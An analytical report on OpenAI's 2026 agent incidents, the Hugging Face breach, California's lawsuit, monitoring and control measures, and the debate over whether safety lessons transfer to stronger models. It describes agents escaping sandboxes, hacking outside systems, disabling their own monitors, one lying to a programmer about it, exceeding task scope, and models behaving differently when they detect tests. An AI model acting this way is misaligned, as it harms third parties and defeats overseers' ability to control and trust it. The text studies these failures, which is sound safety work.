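On 21 July, a day after publishing this account, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the breach began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them offline, compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and entered Hugging Face's systems. They also exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 was also involved, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

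OpenAI probably knew that a persistent model could escape a sandbox before its agents attacked Hugging Face. By 20 July, the long-running model had been back in limited staff use for several weeks, so its failures must have come earlier. OpenAI had responded to them by strengthening the safeguards around that model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a separate evaluation, and OpenAI apparently hadn't applied what it learned from staff use to secure that environment in time.

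OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. It tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from the breach. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is more informative than the first replay because it includes times, but it covers a single incident that OpenAI already knew in detail.

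In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company had concluded that its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities written mostly in December 2023, was out of date for models that could hack autonomously.

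### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet because of a fault in the network's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the task, according to 日本時事新聞, so nearly all the delay came after a person was involved.

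OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks. This was the second pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to stop models faster. It can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the monitor can give that order without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, OpenAI's most advanced research models can't produce output until it is working again.

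Even the slower response in September might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If the monitor had raised an alert after 30 minutes and staff had taken two and a half hours to act, they would have stopped the agents about three hours after their escape, more than a day before the breach. Stopping agents faster matters more when they can do irreversible harm quickly, for instance by publishing something that strangers then read.

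OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro reported that the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks, and in November OpenAI was still holding it back. This is probably the best example from 2026 of OpenAI acting on a bad result before customers had a model. By contrast, it had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 despite measuring declines in their behaviour. The evidence against Astra came from testing inside the company, though, so the case doesn't show that releasing agents to customers is a good way to find such failures.

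### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing coding tasks for its staff had weakened the systems meant to detect misbehaviour. In the first, on 3 October, someone had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include automatic safety notifications and suppressed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

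Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

OpenAI said that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The long-running model ignored an instruction to post only to Slack, while the agent in October applied an instruction about Slack too broadly. Training a model to remember its instructions may prevent the first mistake, but avoiding the second requires the model to understand what the user meant.

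OpenAI didn't class either case among its most severe, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. It is making monitoring harder to disable and testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify it. Clearer wording and better-protected monitors should help if the agents misunderstood their instructions. But if they tend to avoid oversight, reported failures might fall only because OpenAI is detecting fewer of them.

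### What product releases could have taught

| Case | Where it arose | Whether customers' use could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub post and avoided scanner, reported in July | Limited staff use; the GitHub post came during an internal evaluation | Only if customers had an equally persistent model |
| Australian government websites, June | Development or testing, possibly training | Unlikely |
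| Hugging Face breach, July | Evaluation | Very unlikely |
| Questions to an outside chatbot, September | Training | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its tasks | Testing before release | Partly, since released agents also exceed their instructions |
| Weakened monitoring, October | Staff use | Partly, since customers also ask agents to edit monitoring code |

The Australian case is the hardest to classify as training or deployment. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on government websites in June 2026. The case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page acknowledges "unauthorized model activity" affecting Australian government websites. 日本時事新聞 mentions a model in training that got past the access controls of a government statistics site and took data. If that is the same case, it arose in training.

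OpenAI can learn little about models in training from how customers use its released ones, because the models and the conditions are so different. Models in training haven't completed the safety training and reviews that OpenAI requires before release. Researchers also run much larger groups of agents than the company would normally offer the public, such as the 10,000 they used to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

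The October failures are closer to what happens in ordinary products. A customer might ask Codex to copy part of a payment program, and the agent might leave out the code that alerts staff to suspicious transfers. OpenAI could check a sample of such jobs, with customers' permission, to learn whether its agents also remove other companies' safeguards.

### Two readings of the July case

OpenAI presents the long-running model as a success for iterative deployment and argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Operator and the first Codex couldn't have shown how this model would behave, because the models behind them were less persistent. If OpenAI had released the new model straight to customers, the model would have run in thousands of sandboxes, many probably weaker than OpenAI's own.

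A critic can say that OpenAI had been releasing agent products for eighteen months and still had no test that caught this behaviour. The company had trained the model to keep working on difficult problems, so it could have predicted that the model would also keep trying when it met a restriction. OpenAI could test for this without customers by giving a model a task, blocking the easiest way to finish it, and letting the model run for several hours. The GitHub post happened during an internal evaluation, which makes it an odd example of something that only deployment could reveal.

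The July case is good evidence for giving a new model to a few closely monitored people first, but weak evidence that releasing earlier agents had prepared OpenAI for a more persistent one. Starting with a small group still didn't prevent an irreversible leak, although the harm was minor.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents had escaped.

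The state also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI launched its public framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour with only six reports, though it may count cases differently there.

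OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the breach and to stronger safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the other remedies could matter much more, though the court might count violations differently.

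The dispute over what OpenAI could have foreseen also affects the argument for iterative deployment. OpenAI may not have been able to predict which system its agents would attack, but it could have anticipated, without a real breach, that agents being tested on hacking might try to escape a weak sandbox.

The Los Angeles Times also quotes an earlier essay in which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for distributing AI widely while society builds protections against its failures. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. But the Hugging Face breach mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a cautious public release would not have prevented it.

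### The November procedure

Two days after California sued, OpenAI published the procedure that now governs how a model moves from research to staff use to public release. A model must pass safety reviews before each move, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those reviews.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It keeps models in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also has groups of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does. This is a sensible response to persistence, because a model that gives up early would be a poor test of the sandbox.

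The rules change sharply when staff begin using a model for their work. A model that trained offline can then reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk, and relies more on the model's alignment and on blocking dangerous actions. Before giving staff access, it tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and whether its reasoning is easy to monitor, and it replays past Codex work. It requires staff who use Codex to keep Auto-review on by default, and it monitors everything the model does.

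OpenAI could make this step smaller by first giving a model access to the internet but not the source code, or to a copy of the code but not the systems that run the company. If the model then misbehaved, it would do less damage and the cause would be easier to identify.

Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, including automated attacks, and reviews alerts raised during staff use. Outsiders also test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse and misaligned behaviour, including patterns across several accounts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the procedure, OpenAI expects that requiring additional evidence will slow its releases.

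In September, while training was paused, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it would be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

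By 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the requirements for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. They didn't say how the limits would be enforced. The proposal would at least require a condition to be met before a model advanced, which OpenAI didn't do when it gave Codex internet access.

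### The outside assessors

Anyone who paid for Operator could attack it, as Rehberger did, and publish the results. Outsiders can't attack a model that only OpenAI's staff can use, so they learn about its failures when OpenAI reports them or when, as with Hugging Face, a failure damages somebody else.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will examine the alignment tests themselves. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models,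 will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

The access is narrower than Altman promised in September, when he said assessors would have "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

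In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

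Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the type mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The two organizations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how test results affect release decisions. It could then check whether a bad result had ever kept a model from moving to the next stage.

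## The arguments over whether lessons reach more capable models

Iterative deployment depends partly on the claim that OpenAI can learn from today's agents how to make later, more capable ones safe. This is a bolder claim than OpenAI needs to justify holding back a model that failed a test, because the test result is evidence about that same model. People can agree about everything Operator and Codex did and still disagree about how much they can infer from it about a system nobody has built yet.

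### The case for transfer

The case that lessons carry over has four premises:

1. AI improves continuously rather than in sudden jumps.
2. Each model resembles the one before it, so what makes one safe will probably help with the next.
3. Serious failures appear first in mild forms, while people can still correct them.
4. Society adapts as AI improves, for example by strengthening computer security.

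In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI stressed steady progress and the time it gives society to adapt. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, defended the premise about mild failures in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He was responding to the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with present methods would kill everyone.

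Barak expects agents to do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, over many generations of models. If these agents had bad aims, he argues, people would see increasingly serious failures long before a catastrophe. There would be no warning only if one generation after another hid its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He accepts that people might explain the warnings away, but says humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all". He also expects people to use AI to defend themselves and to study the next models.

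OpenAI's own record gives some support to the view that lessons from weaker models carry over to more capable ones. In February 2025, Operator spent $31 on a box of eggs without permission, and in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. In both cases the agents did something nobody had authorised, and the milder failure came first. But a mild failure can warn a developer that a problem exists without showing how to solve it on a larger scale, and nobody could have learned from the egg purchase how to secure a test of hacking ability.

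### The case against transfer

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, challenged the assumption of steady progress in his reply to OpenAI. He worries that a new model may cross a threshold beyond which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the danger, though he doesn't expect an overnight leap. He thinks several past releases, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, plausibly crossed such thresholds. He expects safeguards to fail just as failures become more dangerous, because the same new ability can cause both.

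The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 is a small example. Its persistence got it past the sandbox and let it publish something OpenAI couldn't take back. A small gain in ability can be enough for such a change, because a model that searches slightly longer than the last one may be the first to find a hole.

Mowshowitz also doubts that layers of protection will keep failing independently. The skills that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others, so he worries that "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". A good record with weak agents would then lead people to overestimate how well the same layers would protect against a strong one.

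A model may also behave well only while it is weak or being watched. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after an AI could kill everyone or resist correction. Developers can test safely only in the earlier period, but the results have to hold in the later one. They compare this to testing a co-worker for the job of dictator by having him pretend to be dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

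Developers can't easily get around this by faking the opportunity. If an AI believes a fake weapon is real, people can fool it, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a more capable AI looking at a real weapon is in a noticeably different situation.

Finally, the first serious failure may be impossible to correct. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a careful developer that at first runs a superintelligent model only in a secure sandbox. The model escapes through a flaw in the sandbox, persuades someone to let it out, or behaves well until people approve a full release. Staging the release doesn't help, because nobody gets the chance to use what they learn from the failure.

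Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to trial and error in general. In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, explains that they think humanity could solve the problem by iterating if it could try again after failing, as early aircraft builders did.

### Does gradual progress give more than one chance?

In reply, Barak revised the comparison with the dictator. He wrote that agents already hold real jobs with real consequences and will take on larger ones step by step, as if the co-worker became the actual mayor of a town and then governed a province. Yudkowsky replied under the post that the gap he meant lies between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is smooth, lessons learned before that point must still hold after it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another critic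 of the book, also identifies the likely crux as whether gradual progress gives developers more than one shot.

One commenter in the same discussion replied that differences between two situations don't always matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, critics have to show why an agent's good behaviour in particular would not carry over.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from physics. Newton's laws made excellent predictions for centuries, but an engineer who used them to send a craft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would fail. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that a theory can pass a huge number of tests and still fail under new conditions, but not how often that happens.

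The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that developers must rely on an AI to reject dangerous options they can't safely offer it in a test. People sometimes manage without such a test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon without rehearsing on its surface. An AI also needs to be safe only with the temptations it will actually meet, not with every imaginable one. But fewer tests are safe as AI becomes more capable. For instance, an agent that can break into most computers is dangerous to test on most computers.

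Another commenter on Barak's post made the objection more precise. If AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide bad aims, but can take over only at a much higher level, researchers could study only the AIs too weak to hide their aims. Those AIs may differ in important ways from the ones that can. Barak answered that bad tendencies would grow gradually from model to model and show up in real use well before AIs were able to take over.

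For now, the evidence favours Barak on one point, that models are bad at hiding what they do. The long-running model wrote openly that it was working around a security scanner. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's tests show it can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing any down. Barak's argument depends on people noticing early failures, and they may get worse at this as models improve.

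In its strict form, the critics' argument also concerns only AI that could defeat everyone. If it is right, lessons from one version of Codex could still help with the next, but even a long series of such successes wouldn't settle whether the final step to AI that powerful is safe.

Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' minds. One wanted failure rates near zero on safety tasks that models can already do, such as never deleting whole codebases, before anyone develops more capable models. OpenAI's agents would not meet that standard, since GPT-5.6 Sol still destroyed the user's changes in 17% of cases in OpenAI's test. Another commenter warned against treating lower rates as progress in themselves, because a developer can reduce the failures it sees without affecting those it misses.

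Continuous progress can also be too fast to learn from. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will take one year. At that pace, a four-month research preview would span 12 to 20 months of progress at today's rate, so the model it tested might be obsolete before the preview ended.

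### Which lessons should travel best

Lessons about things that stay the same when the model changes are more likely to last, but they are often grouped with other lessons in this dispute.

OpenAI's lessons about users should carry over best to more capable models, because the same people will be using them. Codex users grew tired of approving commands and wrote rules that let every Python script run without approval, and users of Anthropic's rival product did the same. People will probably tire of the next agent's approval requests too. Their habits can still change, most likely towards less checking, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives them fewer reasons to check.

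General facts about attackers should apply fairly well to more capable models. Criminals will still want money and passwords, and will still hide instructions in whatever an agent reads. Particular attacks are less likely to keep working. Some wordings work on many models, but more than a third of the attacks that had fooled an earlier version of Operator failed against the final model, even without mitigations. Unlike tired users, attackers also study a defence in order to beat it, and better AI helps them do so.

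A catalogue of failure types stays useful for a long time because anything an agent has done once is worth testing for again. OpenAI reported that when it improved its long-running model on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in real use. But a catalogue leaves some failures out. Pachocki gives an example from the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Training had apparently taught the models to follow that rule without teaching them the reason for it.

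Failure rates measured on one model are a poor guide to the next, because they depend on the model, its mix of tasks and its safeguards, and OpenAI usually changes all three at once. For example, ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks less often than the version of Operator released two months earlier. OpenAI also forecasts failure rates by replaying conversations with the new model, but even these forecasts can be far off, as the one for calculator hacking was.

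Evidence about a model's aims should be the least likely to apply to more capable models. Developers mostly infer aims from behaviour, and a model waiting to pursue different aims behaves just like one that shares its developer's aims, as long as waiting is to its advantage. New training may also change a model's aims. Pachocki concedes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization" and thinks OpenAI is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

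Carlsmith notes that researchers can test an AI in an enormous variety of situations, change its training slightly, and test it again, none of which psychologists can do with people. He thinks developers may soon examine AIs far more thoroughly than anyone examines the humans they trust most. Such testing would give stronger evidence about a model's aims than months of ordinary use, in which the same few situations recur.

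### What a clean record can prove

Two short calculations show why failure rates are so hard to carry forward. Suppose that an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, and let *p* be its true chance of failing at each one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

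If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above one in 1,000. The bound applies to the same model doing the same kind of task. When OpenAI replaces the model, the count strictly restarts at zero. The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one if the two are alike, but the dispute is over how alike they are.

The second calculation concerns longer tasks. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious failure at each step, its chance of at least one failure in a task of *k* steps is

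1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᵏ.

This is 0.02% over 20 steps, about 2% over 2,000 steps, and about 18% over 20,000 steps. The increase comes only from the length of the work, since the model's tendencies are the same in each case.

The calculations show how an honest report on short tasks can mislead readers about long ones. If a developer watches an agent complete 15,000 tasks of 20 steps each and sees no failures, those 300,000 steps rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000 per step. The agent could still fail in 18% of 20,000-step tasks. To show that fewer than 1% of those long tasks fail, the developer would need to see about 300 of them, or 300,000 short tasks, completed without a failure.

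Wide release can supply many tasks quickly. If each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work gave an agent one task a week, they would produce 300,000 tasks in under two hours. But someone would have to check whether each task had failed, and short tasks can substitute for long ones only if late steps are no riskier than early ones. Late steps are probably riskier, because OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as sessions grew longer.

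The arithmetic doesn't clearly favour either side. Barak cites measurements by METR suggesting that the length of task AI can handle roughly quadruples each year. If the number of steps grows at the same rate, it would go from 20 to 20,000 in about five years, and the chance of failure per task would rise each year from 0.02% to 0.08%, 0.3%, 1.3%, 5% and then 18%. A developer that kept counting failures would notice the increase early, as Barak predicts. But the calculation leaves out the critics' fear that the risk at each step might itself jump once a model finds an opportunity worth taking.

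### Models that notice tests

Whenever developers test a model before release, they also assume that it behaves as it would in real use. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one test record and one real record at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best, and the figure rose from 78% to 83% across OpenAI's three models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the distinction between tests and real use in the internal activity of all six models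 it examined, so a model can register that it is in a test without mentioning it.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on reasoning models. The effect probably varies between models, which makes it hard to correct for. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

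OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during training meant only to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI also tracked metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% before the later stages of training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The training may have worked, or the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell which.

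Observing real use avoids much of the problem, because real conversations contain few of the cues that let models recognize tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), but in only 0.018% of real conversations. This advantage, which artificial tests lack, is a good argument for learning from deployment.

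Real use still involves oversight. A model might behave well with customers only because it expects someone to check, and misbehave when it concludes that nobody will. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's Codex conversations, but that figure covers only reasoning that the model wrote down.

Iterative deployment could make this worse. OpenAI warns that when developers turn the failures they catch into tests and train models to pass them, they may keep selecting for models that misbehave only where they won't be caught. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in ten sessions and the monitor detects eight. If OpenAI trains on those eight, the next model may stop deleting files in situations the monitor covers but continue in others. The number of detected failures would fall whether or not the model had stopped everywhere.

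Everyday use also offers few chances to do something catastrophic. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The institute argues that if people later give models the same tasks for real, the models will be just as suspicious then, so the tests will still be a reasonable guide. This argument holds only if the model can't check whether the task is real, for instance by seeing whether a bank transfer went through.

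### Can "learning" justify any launch?

OpenAI earns money from the agents it says it is learning from. Mowshowitz considers iterative deployment "primarily a business case". In 2025 he thought the safety case supported it too, but he regarded that as essentially a coincidence, which could end while the business case continued.

A motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but "learning" can justify a launch whatever happens. If an agent causes no visible harm, the company can conclude that it was safe to release. If it does cause harm, the company can say that deployment revealed a problem no test would have found. Because the argument fits either outcome, it can't help anyone decide whether to launch. It would help if OpenAI said beforehand what it expected to learn, why it couldn't learn it more safely, and what result would make it withdraw the product. It published no such conditions when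 it gave Codex internet access. Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof is strongest in such cases.

Releases also have effects that no later fix can reverse. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered less for what OpenAI learned from it than for the money and attention it drew to the industry, and to OpenAI in particular. Rivals can study or copy a released model, and the habit of shipping models as soon as they are ready spreads from one company to the next. Switching off a faulty agent, which OpenAI can do within minutes, doesn't end a race that the agent helped to start. If competition shortens the time between models, there is less time to learn from each one.

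Defenders reply that keeping a model from the public leaves its flaws in place and means fewer people can find them. A company that skipped four releases and then launched the fifth model would expose users to all the changes at once, with no experience of the stages between. Its competitors might release similar systems anyway. These points are strong against never releasing anything but weaker against waiting another three months, which delays the lessons without losing them.

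Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, since people will need capable, trustworthy AI to secure computer systems against other AI. But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he doesn't think any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His doubt is notable because OpenAI has justified releasing models partly by what it learns from doing so.

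OpenAI has sometimes acted against its commercial interest. It paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably cost it a lot of money. Alarming results can therefore lead OpenAI to stop, although the smaller declines it measured in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did not.

### Staged use without public release

A developer can also learn in stages without releasing a model to the public. Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly be much bolder with closed iterative deployment than with open, because it has better options if something goes wrong. He seems to use "closed" to mean that the company keeps control of the model rather than publishing its weights. Restricting a model to the developer's own staff gives the company even more control, since it knows every user, can record every session, and doesn't give rivals a product to copy.

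OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows that internal use before release can reveal new types of failure while few people have access. It also gives fair early estimates of failure rates, because staff use the same model that OpenAI may later release. It is much less informative about how ordinary people behave, since OpenAI's programmers don't use the model at work for tasks like managing a grandparent's bank account. Few criminals will attack a tool they can't reach, so OpenAI has to pay experts to simulate their attacks.

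Internal use also has the incentive problem. A model that speeds up OpenAI's own research is valuable to the company before any customer pays for it, and outsiders can less easily check whether the risk was worth taking. A model kept inside the company can also cause harm outside it, as happened with Hugging Face.

In 2025, OpenAI listed some options between staff use and a general launch, including limiting a model to trusted users or constrained settings. A hospital or a bank, for instance, could try an agent on its own systems under contract, with its staff reporting every mistake. This would supply realistic tasks and users who don't work for OpenAI, but the group would be smaller and more careful than the public.

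OpenAI also suggested releasing the tools or technologies an AI develops instead of the AI itself. For example, if a model is very good at finding security flaws, the company could publish fixes for them and withhold the model. People would get much of the benefit, and experts could check each fix before anyone installed it. But OpenAI would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves when it works unsupervised with access to a customer's account.
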